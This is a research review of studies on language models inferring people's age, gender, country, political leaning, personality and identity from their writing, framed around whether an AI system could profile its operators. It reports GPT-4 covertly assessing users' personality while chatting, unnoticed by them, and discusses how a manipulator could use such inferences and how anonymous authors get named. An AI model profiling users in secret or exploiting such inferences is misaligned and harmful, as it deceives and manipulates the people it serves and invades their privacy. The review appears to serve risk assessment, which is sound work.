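Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit data, for privacy reasons, so other groups could not test new models on it. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) offered a substitute, SynthPAI, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 generated profiles of 300 fictional people, then wrote 7,823 comments for them, about 26 each, in 103 simulated Reddit threads. Its instructions were to reflect each person's profile without stating the facts outright. Human judges could barely tell the comments from real Reddit comments, with an accuracy of 51.9%. Of 18 models tested on inferring the profiles, GPT-4 scored highest at 76%, roughly ten points below its score on the real profiles.

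Invented authors could have solved the selection problem. Every profile lists all eight attributes, so the researchers knew the answers to all 2,400 possible questions, including those human readers couldn't answer. But they scored only 1,110 of these questions. A human reviewer, working from GPT-4's suggestions, marked which attributes a reader could infer from the comments, and the researchers dropped every label that didn't match the profile. The remaining labels are true, which is an improvement on PersonalReddit. But the human reader scores 100% by construction, so a model can't do better than the human on this test.

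Before some were discarded in the clean-up, the human labels matched the profiles 83% of the time. If the Reddit labellers were about as reliable, roughly one in six of their answers was wrong, and GPT-4 was marked correct for making some of the same mistakes. The comparison is loose because the Reddit study dropped its least certain labels and real people leave different clues from invented ones.

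Newer scores on SynthPAI vary more between research groups than between models. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.6% for GPT-4o and 67.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on unprotected text. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.7% for GPT-4o with what is meant to be the same method, the 2023 study's direct prompting. Part of the 18-point gap probably comes from scoring. Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 labels from 269 of the invented people, about a third of the possible questions. They also accepted the right country when the answer was a city, which the 2023 study counted separately as "less precise".

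Better models have improved scores less than one might expect. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for eight attributes. With direct prompting, GPT-4 averages 78% and GPT-5 80%. The paper's own system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four AI agents that plan, fetch posts, extract clues and resolve contradictions, and it raises GPT-5's average to 90%. But when Khan and colleagues ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4o, it scored 88.3%, slightly below direct prompting. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may well do better, though the human labels limit how high they can score.

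Du and colleagues also tried AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, with an even more forgiving human check. Two of the researchers judged whether 1,000 of the system's inferences were correct. They accepted every inference that AutoProfiler had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, about 98% of the total. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knew the true answers. Finding someone else's inference convincing is easier than making it independently, and a convincing inference can still be false.

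GraphProfiler, Khan and colleagues' system, turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts, such as a part-time job, a tight budget or a university deadline. It then answers questions from that network and cites the posts behind each answer. It scored 86.7% on the 700 SynthPAI labels, so the selection problem applies here too. The system trades a little accuracy for its citations.

Its second test takes age and sex labels from tags that 208 real Reddit users had attached to their own names, rather than from what a reader could infer. The researchers removed comments that stated either fact directly. GraphProfiler was right 84.6% of the time, and direct prompting was right 92.1% of the time, even though seven histories were too long for it. These are strong results, but each person had written about 450 comments on average.

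The citations help show what a much shorter text would reveal. For a typical inference, GraphProfiler cited about 3% of the person's posts. When a model saw only those posts, it recovered the person's age or sex 51.9% of the time. With the same number of random posts by the same person, the rate was 7.5%. Random guesses at sex alone would score higher than that, so the model presumably declined to answer in most cases, but the random posts evidently gave it little evidence. A few ordinary lines from an operator are more like the random posts, since an AI system would need a long record to search to find posts like the cited ones.

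## Age, gender, country and politics, tested against what people report

Asking authors about themselves brings in people whose writing gives little away, whom human labellers have to leave out.

Zaman and Garimella did this with ChatGPT users, whose messages resemble an operator's more closely than Reddit comments do. In February 2026, 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small tasks. Donors gave their age and country in a survey, and their gender came from the site's records.

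Donors included personal information in about a third of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection, most often about work, education or daily habits. Few of those messages were mainly about the writer's age (1.5%) or gender (0.3%). To test what could be inferred without explicit self-descriptions, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, flag every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as one beginning "As a single mother", and then deleted those messages. The same model then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

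The model's weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The model barely beat a conventional classifier on age, where one trained on vocabulary, sentence length and similar features scored 0.48.

The country score should be read with some caution. The filter's instructions didn't mention places, so a request for jobs in Lahore would probably have passed. The paper's introduction reports that other software removed place names, but its methods section describes that software only as a tool for counting disclosures, so it is unclear whether the names were removed. Many Brazilians also wrote in Portuguese, so identifying their country took no subtle inference.

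In a preliminary check on 100 users, Llama-3.3-70B got 83% of countries, 76% of genders and 51% of age brackets right, compared with 68%, 62% and 38% for a model about a ninth of its size. Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the strongest current models, so a frontier model might do better still, unless it refused to guess.

The table shows how many users the model placed correctly as it read more of each history.

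| Share of history read | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the largest group) | 43% | 66% | 40% |
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

After reading the first 5% of a history, the smallest share the researchers tried, the model was only seven points better on gender than answering "man" for everyone. On age, it was three points better than always naming the most common bracket.

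Zaman and Garimella also measured how much of a history the model needed before its guess became correct and stayed correct. Excluding users the model never got right, the median was 5% for country and gender and 70% for age. Changing guesses probably explain much of the high median for age, because overall accuracy for age rose only three points after the first quarter of a history. It fell from 52% to 43% between the 60% and 65% marks, then recovered.

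### Stereotypes behind the errors

The model correctly identified 181 of the 360 women, or about half, and classified 165 as men. It classified only 56 of the 697 men as women. It missed every user aged 45 or over.

Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring shortcuts. The model treated questions about Linux, programming or finance as signs that the user was a man. It linked technical skill with the West and fluent English with the United States. It took familiarity with modern software as a sign of youth, even when the user was over 45 and asking about 3D modelling. A model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached an answer, but these explanations are consistent with its mistakes.

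The model missed 51 of the 206 Nigerians and 89 of the 190 Pakistanis. Overall, it placed 113 people in the United States or Britain, and its precision for India suggests it also placed about 60 people there who lived elsewhere. Nobody had told the model that all the users came from four countries. "American" is a reasonable first guess for a fluent English speaker of unknown origin, so some of these errors may come from a wrong base rate rather than a poor reading of the text. An AI system working inside a company would usually know which country its operators are in.

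Shortcuts like these can raise a reader's overall accuracy, since most people who ask about Linux may well be men. But they also lead the reader to misjudge the exceptions, and more text does little to correct this, because a woman who asks about Linux in January will probably ask about it again in March. The model correctly identified 46% of women from a quarter of their history and only 50% from all of it. It correctly identified none of the users aged 45 or over from either amount.

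Operators will probably face the same problem. Their instructions are often technical, so this model would tend to guess that they are young Western men. If most of them are, the guess will usually be right, but it won't help a manipulator tell one operator from another. Even an ideal reader would mistake some women for men, because some women's messages about Linux look just like men's.

### Shorter texts

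Leaving out 32 unusable answers, the gender results above work out at about 0.17 bits per user from months of conversation with a chatbot, compared with at least 0.42 bits for GPT-3.5 from a few paragraphs of self-description in the dating profiles. The gap is striking, even though the models and the people differed and the dating profiles had a more even mix of men and women.

Those paragraphs came from *Language Models Model Us*, which used profiles written on the dating site OkCupid in 2012. The prompt was little more than the text followed by a question, such as whether the author was male or female, and GPT-3.5 had to answer in one word. Besides gender, it did well on college education (79% correct, against 56% for always giving the most common answer) and ethnicity (82%, against 60%). Most of the tests used 300 profiles, so each figure could be off by about five points.

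When the researchers dropped profiles containing words that indicated the author's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%, so obvious giveaways don't explain the result.

The same study also included essays that students wrote on set topics, which are closer to work instructions than dating profiles are. Accuracy on gender fell to 80%. These essays were too recent for GPT-3.5's training data, so the model can't have memorised them. In a brief comparison, a newer GPT-4 model was not clearly more accurate than GPT-3.5.

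A single Reddit post usually contains less evidence about its writer. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) compared GPT-4o with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model they had trained on about 3,000 labelled posts for each task.

| | GPT-4o, no special training | RoBERTa, trained on similar posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76% | 72% |
| Age, in five brackets | 41% | 66% |

GPT-4o's lead on gender could be chance, since the researchers tested it on only 100 posts. RoBERTa's lead on age is too large to be chance, but training also taught RoBERTa which ages were common in the dataset, while GPT-4o had to guess. If most of the writers fell into one or two age brackets, that knowledge alone would raise RoBERTa's score a lot. Yu and colleagues don't report the score a model would get by always naming the largest bracket, so the comparison doesn't show how much either model inferred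 from the posts. They did notice that GPT-4o's wrong answers were often closer to the true age than RoBERTa's.

The researchers then built a mock social network and paid 262 participants to use it for at least five minutes each. For those who agreed, GPT-4o guessed their traits from their profiles, posts, likes and other activity. Its guesses matched the recruitment site's records 78% of the time for gender and 43% for age, and it tended to guess too young. Some participants said they had entered false details on purpose, and any operator could do the same.

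A name can be more useful than a message for inferring gender. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-5 inferred gender from usernames alone with 91% accuracy. It reached only 66% when sorting people into three age groups, even though it also had their profile descriptions and pictures. An AI system that can see an operator's account name or email address may not need to analyse their writing to guess their gender.

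### Party from everyday conversation

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if a writer was closer to the Republicans or the Democrats. Some of the texts came from 3,511 members of the debating site Debate.org who had stated their party on the site. The rest came from about 2,000 Reddit users, half from the forum r/Conservative and half from r/democrats. The researchers labelled these users by the forum in which other members had upvoted their comments, so the Reddit results depend on people's behaviour rather than on what they reported about themselves.

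In this study, a "single text" was everything a person had argued in one debate on Debate.org, or all of a person's collected comments in one forum on Reddit, so it could be fairly long. GPT-4o predicted a writer's party from single texts with an F1 of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. With two groups of similar size, these scores are close to plain accuracy, and a coin flip would score 0.50. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of only about 0.07 bits of information about a writer's party on Debate.org and 0.04 bits on Reddit.

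Those scores include texts about politics. On other topics, GPT-4o scored 0.62 and 0.61, while the best conventional classifiers, which needed thousands of labelled examples, scored 0.61 and 0.58. So for a single non-political text, GPT-4o's main advantage was that it needed no training for the task.

GPT-4o also rated its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Its least confident guesses were about as good as coin flips, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. On Reddit, however, most ratings were low.

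Combining texts greatly improved the guesses. For each person, Lee and colleagues combined the highest-confidence guesses by vote. With only non-political texts, this method raised F1 to 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit. On Debate.org, it used only about 30% of a person's texts.

The Reddit users had written in about 23 forums each. If GPT-4o judged 61% of a person's texts correctly and its mistakes were independent of one another, a simple majority vote over twenty or so texts would be right about 85% of the time. The actual score was lower, even with the weakest guesses left out, presumably because some people sound like the other political side in every forum. The Reddit score also fell from 0.80 to 0.69 in a side analysis that appears to have given GPT-4o only about a fifth of each person's texts at a time.

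Some topics reveal more than others. On Debate.org, combined texts about religion gave an F1 of 0.74, almost the same as texts about politics at 0.75. Science and health came close to 0.70. Sports, music, fashion and films gave weaker results, although a single reference could raise GPT-4o's confidence, such as a mention of Tesla in a discussion of cars or Taylor Swift in a discussion of music. Instructions about a spreadsheet would probably reveal as little as texts about sports and music, or less.

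The label "non-political" was also rather loose. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums by topic, and it put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society and r/Jordan_Peterson_Memes under humour. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on half of the users after using a trained classifier to remove texts that looked political. The combined scores fell to 0.67 on Debate.org and 0.72 on Reddit, which suggests that some of the earlier performance came from political remarks in texts labelled non-political.

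### What moderates would do to the scores

Everyone in the study by Lee and colleagues had either declared a party on a debating site or won approval in a partisan forum. They probably bring up politics more often than most people, and in more recognisable terms. The researchers also had nearly equal numbers from each side and offered the model only two answers. The results therefore could not show errors about people who vote for different parties or don't care about politics.

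*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used posts from a broader sample of 1,000 Twitter users who had answered a survey by the polling company YouGov. Of these users, 44% were Democrats, 22% Republicans and 29% independents, and 5% gave another answer.

GPT-4o sorted Democrats and Republicans correctly about 65% of the time from single debates. Only 66% of this group belongs to either party, so a reader who matched that accuracy on the group's partisans, but had to assign everyone to one of the two parties, would be right about 43% of the time. Calling everyone a Democrat without reading anything would be right 44% of the time. A reader who sorted partisans correctly 80% of the time would be right about 53% of the time across the whole group.

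A model given the make-up of the group could do better by answering "Democrat" when in doubt, or "independent" when a text showed no leaning. Defaulting to "Democrat" would only exploit the base rate and add nothing about the individual. Answering "independent" would require the model to detect when a text shows no leaning. The sample had no moderates, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would do that or would confidently assign them to a party.

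Zaman and Garimella asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 212 of their Indian donors had voted for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in the 2024 general election. Given their complete ChatGPT histories, the model reached a weighted F1 of 0.52, its lowest score among the six traits tested in this group. It scored 0.46 from the same people's Google searches and 0.29 from the YouTube videos they had watched.

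### Results from newer models

Pagan and colleagues also tested what newer models could infer from a single tweet. The tweets averaged 92 characters, and more than half of them contained a link. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, was right about gender 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "female". It placed people correctly on a five-step political scale from left to right 35% of the time, compared with 31% for always answering "centre".

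For the other traits, including age and party, it did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Its 79% accuracy on race only matched the share of authors who were white. It correctly identified the race of 96% of the white authors and 17% of the Black authors.

The other two models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to guess for between 76% and 99% of the posts, depending on the trait. A model that refuses to guess may still have inferred something. In the main experiment, the researchers asked the same three models to rank tweets without telling them who wrote each one, and the rankings favoured some groups over others. Differences in topic, length and tone explained only part of this. The models may have been responding to signs of who wrote the tweets, or to features of the writing that the researchers hadn't measured.

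*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Brianne Lee, 2026) tested the strongest models in these studies, but on a much smaller sample of only three short answers to an exam question about happiness, handwritten by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, while the oldest joked about hockey tickets, so guessing from the usual age stereotypes would give the wrong answer. In one version, each model had to match the answers to the three ages and genders, and in another it had to estimate the ages without any options. The table counts an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years, or if the model gave a range that included 17.

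| Model | Answers matched correctly | 17-year-old's age estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 0% |
| Random matching | 33% | – |

OpenAI's models improved from 25% to 63% in about two years, and Claude Fable 5 made almost no mistakes in the matching task. But each model saw the same three texts repeatedly, so the percentages show how consistently it handled those texts and are weak evidence of how often it would be right about other writers. The options also made the task much easier, since they revealed that one of the writers was 17. Without them, even the best model was usually wrong about the 17-year-old, the kind of writer a chatbot provider would want to identify when estimating ages to protect minors.

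In the matching task, the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88% but did worse than random guessing. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when it was wrong, although its confidence had been informative in the study of political alignment. Claude Fable 5 was the only model whose confidence rose with its accuracy, and it rose only slightly.

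Accuracy has therefore improved on one unusual task, in which stronger models were less easily misled by style. On ordinary short texts from a broad sample, the newest result comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it shows no sign of a large improvement in inferring age or politics. Models stronger than Sonnet 4.5 might do better on the same tweets.

Small changes to the prompt also made a large difference to scores in Brianne Lee's matching task. Adding one sentence pointing out that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84%, so a plain prompt can understate what a model can infer. But adding that the answers came from a community-college biology exam lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 94% to 69%. An AI system that knows where an operator works may make a similar mistake if it treats the workplace as evidence about the person.

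## Personality, tested against questionnaires

Researchers nearly always compare a reader's guesses about personality with people's own questionnaire answers because personality, unlike age or country, isn't on record anywhere.

Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five. Openness means curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness means order and self-discipline, and extraversion means sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness means warmth, trust and cooperation. Neuroticism means a tendency to worry and get upset easily, though some studies reverse this scale and call it emotional stability. Most people fall near the middle of each scale, so "introvert" and "extravert" describe only the two ends of the extraversion scale.

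On a personality questionnaire, people rate how well short statements describe them, from 1 to 5. The BFI-10, one of the shortest, has two statements per trait. For conscientiousness they are "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy". The laziness rating counts in reverse, so someone who answers 4 to the first and 2 to the second scores 4. The BFI-2 has twelve statements per trait, so one careless answer changes the score less.

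### From Facebook likes to chatbots

Before chatbots, researchers trained programs to infer personality using data from people who had taken a personality test and shared their online activity. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* describes such programs, which learned from Facebook likes, status updates and browsing histories. One that used social media language came close to or exceeded the accuracy of human judges who had limited information.

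Much of the data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people real psychometric tests and showed them their results. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) used the same data to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. The models read each person's last 200 status updates in batches of 20, and the researchers averaged the ratings. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, the correlations with the questionnaire scores were between 0.29 and 0.33, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

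Work messages look more like the texts in *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (2023), for which 155 Czechs each wrote four letters of about 200 words: a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. The paper calls ChatGPT's performance competitive with that of human raters. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues judged the same results less favorably in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), noting that the human raters and the writers' partners consistently did better.

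### What a correlation of 0.27 is worth

Zhu and colleagues' interviews are a harder test, because the speakers described events in their lives. The speakers included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, first-year students and people who had been through an injury or trauma. Interviewers asked about the previous day and then about stressful or happy experiences, and the transcripts averaged almost 3,000 words.

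The highest correlation was 0.27, for the single statement "tends to be lazy". Among whole traits, conscientiousness had the highest correlation, at 0.25, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. For "is outgoing, sociable", every model's guesses had a slight negative correlation with the questionnaire answers.

If guesses and true scores follow a joint bell curve, a simple formula gives the chance that a guess puts someone on the correct side of the median:

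P(correct side) = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

The reason is geometric. If people are scattered evenly in every direction around a point, one line through the point can separate those the reader guesses are above the median from the rest, and a second line can separate those who are actually above it. The lines coincide when r is 1 and cross at 90° when r is 0. When r is 0.27, they cross at about 74°. The reader is wrong about everyone in the two 74° wedges between the lines, which together take up 148 of the 360 degrees, or 41%.

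With a correlation of 0.27, the reader correctly guesses whether someone is above or below the median on a trait about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the five traits were independent and the reader did this well on each, it would get all five right for about 7% of people, compared with 3% by chance.

A manipulator can choose which guesses to act on. Suppose the reader picks out the tenth of operators it considers most anxious. With a correlation of 0.27, about 20% of them would really belong to the most anxious tenth, twice the base rate. That could help someone who can message thousands of people without risk. It is a poor basis for manipulating one particular operator, who may report a clumsy attempt.

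The correlations for agreeableness and conscientiousness rose to about 0.22 with 1,000 tokens of text instead of 100, but the full transcripts did no better.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* that the models mistake a passing state for a lasting trait. One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and friends. The model rated this person 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but the person's own questionnaire answers gave a score of 2. The models also agreed with one another much more than with the participants, at least when they answered without writing out their reasoning. They seem to share an idea of what an extravert sounds like that often doesn't fit the individual.

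### One text per person

*LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) comes closest to testing what a model can infer from a few lines of text. Five models each read one text per writer and labelled the writer high or low on every trait.

The shortest texts were Facebook statuses averaging 17 words. Of 50 combinations of model, prompt and trait, four showed a statistically detectable link with the questionnaire, compared with the two or three that chance alone would produce.

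The next texts were introductions that graduate students had posted in a course forum, averaging 89 words. Only extraversion could be inferred with any regularity, in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt. Much of that came from the topics the students wrote about. When the researchers masked topical words and left mainly grammatical and emotional ones, GPT-4o-mini's correlation for extraversion fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Its explanations often mentioned sport and fitness, but just as often when it wrongly called someone extraverted as when it was right.

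Predictions were better from essays averaging 672 words, in which people wrote down whatever came to mind. This is close to a best case for ordinary prose. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions correlated weakly with all five traits, at 0.12 to 0.22. If people are split evenly into high and low groups on a trait, a correlation of 0.22 means guessing the right group 61% of the time. Masking the topical words barely changed the results for agreeableness and openness, so some of the evidence lies in small words and tone, which even a careful writer would find hard to disguise.

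Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, half of which were no longer than 25 words. No combination of model and prompt gave consistently reliable predictions. But their simpler prompt included the instruction "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person", which makes it a poor test of inference about authors. Their longer prompt, which described each trait in detail, biased the models towards finding the trait in everyone.

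ChatGPT also rated the Czech letter-writers too favourably on every trait. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* announced a study in November 2026 in which ten people and six chatbots judged 70 people from their written self-descriptions. Both groups could draw conclusions about personality, but the chatbots rated the writers' openness and self-esteem higher than the human judges did. This kind of error does not show up in a correlation, because adding a point to everyone's score leaves their order unchanged. The error would matter to a manipulator who needs to know whether a particular operator is confident enough to resist pressure.

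### Chatbots that ask about the person

All these models read text that somebody else had collected. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) used GPT-4 to collect the text as well. They randomly assigned 566 Americans to chat with one of three versions of the model for 15 messages each, without telling them the purpose. GPT-4 then rated each person from the transcript, and the person filled in the BFI-2.

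| GPT-4's instructions | Average correlation | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 54% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 57% |
| Work out the user's Big Five traits without letting them notice | 0.44 | 65% |

The percentages come from the formula above. The helpful assistant is the closest example in this literature to a system that an operator uses for work, and it learned very little. The same model with a hidden purpose learned far more from the same number of messages. People found it as natural and pleasant to talk to as the version that was only getting to know them, so an operator probably couldn't tell from the tone of a chat that the system was assessing them.

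The 0.44 may be a little higher than an AI would achieve in ordinary use. Participants took the questionnaire straight after talking about themselves, which may have made their answers more consistent with what they had just said. They had also signed up for a study and had nothing else to do, whereas someone trying to finish a report might ignore questions about their weekend.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* asked each participant 20 prepared questions, such as how they had handled a recent mistake, and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed up on each answer for up to ten messages. Correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Because there were only 33 participants, the true correlation for extraversion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.77. Participants rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's profiles as equally accurate, but people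 often accept descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone.

Short spoken diaries also work fairly well when the question invites people to reveal themselves. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues asked 108 people to describe the most significant event of each day, including how they behaved and felt. The average participant recorded about 15 entries of 120 words. Six models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated problem traits such as hostility, impulsiveness and proneness to distress. Their averaged ratings correlated at 0.42 with participants' self-reports, and at 0.61 for distress. Participants completed the self-reports on the same days as the diaries, and agreement is easier when both cover the same fortnight than when predicting a lifelong tendency. The statistical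 method also removed some of the noise that lowers correlations in other studies.

What people type into ChatGPT of their own accord seems less informative. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 users and trained the small model RoBERTa to sort the users into three levels of each trait. It beat random guessing in several cases but not all. The biggest gain they highlight was for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline, or about 48% if the baseline was a one-in-three guess. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a top accuracy of 61%, which is hard to judge without knowing how many users were in the largest group. Longer histories gave better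 results. A large modern model might infer more from the same chats.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and used each transcript to build an AI agent that answers questions as that person would. They compared the agents' answers with the people's own, adjusting for how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. These interviews cover a life at length, with the speaker's full cooperation, so success with them doesn't show that an AI could infer personality from a few lines. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) also had models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular people would, but gave them samples of those people's writing instead of interviews. The samples did not consistently improve the models' answers.

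### The ceiling set by the questionnaire

Some of the shortfall is the questionnaire's fault, because people might answer it differently next week. Psychologists call the consistency of a measure its reliability, where 1 means no random noise and 0 means nothing else. The reliabilities of the two measures limit the correlation between them:

largest observable r = √(reliability of the guesses × reliability of the questionnaire)

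*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the BFI-10's reliability in the same interview sample ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness, judged by how well the two statements for each trait agree. Even guesses with no noise could therefore correlate with the questionnaire scores at no more than about 0.65 for openness and 0.83 for conscientiousness.

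A reader's guesses are noisy too. A model gives nearly the same scores if it reads the same transcript twice, but it might give different scores after reading another conversation with the same person. In the diary study, the models' ratings had an average reliability of 0.70, which would lower the ceilings to about 0.55 and 0.70.

Bad questionnaires can't explain why the models did so poorly on these interviews. Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling estimates what it would be without the noise. For the best trait result in the original interview study, correcting for the questionnaire's noise alone raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30 (0.25 divided by 0.83). The reader would then be right about 60% of the time instead of 58%. Two-statement scales can be more reliable than the agreement between their statements suggests, because the statements deliberately cover different sides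 of a trait. If so, the correction would be even smaller.

### Training on the answers

The same 2026 paper also tested whether training on questionnaire scores helps. With prompting alone, GPT-5 mini's best result was 0.16. After further training (fine-tuning) on the interviews and scores of 80% of the participants, GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness among the remaining 20%. Neuroticism came to about 0.4, and openness stayed slightly below zero.

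Taken at face value, this result contradicts the pessimistic reading of the earlier ones. The interviews would have contained plenty of evidence about personality, and the models would only have needed to learn how it relates to questionnaire scores. An employer that has its staff's personality test results and work messages could train such a model on them.

But 0.72 is 86% of the ceiling for conscientiousness, which is suspiciously high for one interview. The participants came from five earlier studies that used different questions, so it is easy to tell from a transcript whether the speaker is a firefighter or a student. If average scores differed between the five groups, a model could do well by recognising the group and guessing its average. A much simpler method reached 0.58 for conscientiousness when trained on only 82 people, and did worse when trained on all 414. This supports the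 explanation, because a model needs few examples to recognise five groups but should need many to learn the subtle signs of a trait. Zhu and colleagues did not test it. Training on four groups and testing on the fifth would help settle the question.

### Predicting behaviour instead

A questionnaire records how people see themselves, which isn't always how they act. Someone may sincerely describe themselves as calm and still lose their temper whenever a deadline slips. An AI that predicted the outbursts would be more useful to a manipulator than one that matched the questionnaire, but it would score lower on most of these tests.

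Some evidence suggests that AI ratings capture more than how people see themselves. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven models rate people from diaries or recorded streams of thought. The ratings matched self-reports and also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. In the later diary study, every problem trait the models rated was related to what trained interviewers had found in person. The ratings also tracked changes from day to day, correlating at 0.28 with how far someone departed from their own usual level.

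This is good evidence that the models pick up something real, but not that they predict behaviour better than a questionnaire does. The diaries described behaviour and feelings directly, so predicting a bad mood that evening from an account of a quarrel takes little insight. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* says that AI often matched people's self-ratings better than friends and family do, but also that the study took the agreement levels for friends and family from earlier research rather than testing them. It says it is unknown whether AI could predict careers, health or relationships better than self-reports do.

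Mistaking a temporary state for a lasting trait may not hinder a manipulator much. Someone frightened about Thursday's audit might accept reassurance on Wednesday whatever their usual level of neuroticism. Testing a system against questionnaires about lasting traits would not measure whether it can detect that fear.

### Whether stronger models read people better

GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on Facebook updates. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that more sophisticated and more customised models agreed better with self-reports, and that prompting without training did worst. Wright and colleagues got the best agreement by averaging several models, which suggests that each model makes some mistakes that the others don't.

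However, GPT-5 mini did no better than GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews, and none of the five models Harbison and Goel tested had a stable advantage, although they spanned about two years of development. Most of these models were small and cheap. None of the studies used one of the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't rule out a jump in ability.

In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), language models wrote life stories to fit known personality profiles, and other models then tried to recover the profiles from the stories. Average correlations between the recovered and original profiles were 0.64 to 0.75 across six traits. So current models can infer personality well when a text expresses it clearly, which suggests that people's ordinary writing expresses it faintly or in ways the models don't recognise. As with any test on invented people, part of the success must come from the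 writer and reader sharing the same stereotypes.

Models do much better with people described in their training data. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared personality ratings of 226 public figures by GPT-4 and 600 people. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.76 to 0.87. These ratings measure reputation, which may differ from how the figures would describe themselves. Still, an operator's public record may reveal more about their character than any message does.

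## Naming the author of a text

An operator's public record is useful to an AI system only if the system can identify the operator. Earlier work on identifying a text's author mostly gave the software a list of candidates, samples of their writing or a way to search, but Desai and colleagues gave it none of these.

### One text and no list of candidates

The researchers prompted the model with a single text and asked who wrote it. It had to answer from memory, with a name (or a Reddit username), a list of clues and a confidence level. The researchers had already removed bylines, reviewers' names and similar giveaways from the text.

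If a model's training data included a signed copy of a text, the model could name the author from memory. The study therefore used 18,677 texts that had either never been public or were too new to be in the training data. Most are reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, which never published the reviews or said who wrote which. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study who had helped run the conference, did this part of the experiment alone, so his colleagues never saw the reviews.

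| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 named the author | Claude Opus 5.5 named the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% |
| Unpublished reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56% | 41% |
| New papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46% | 35% |
| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% |
| New signed reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21% | 15% |

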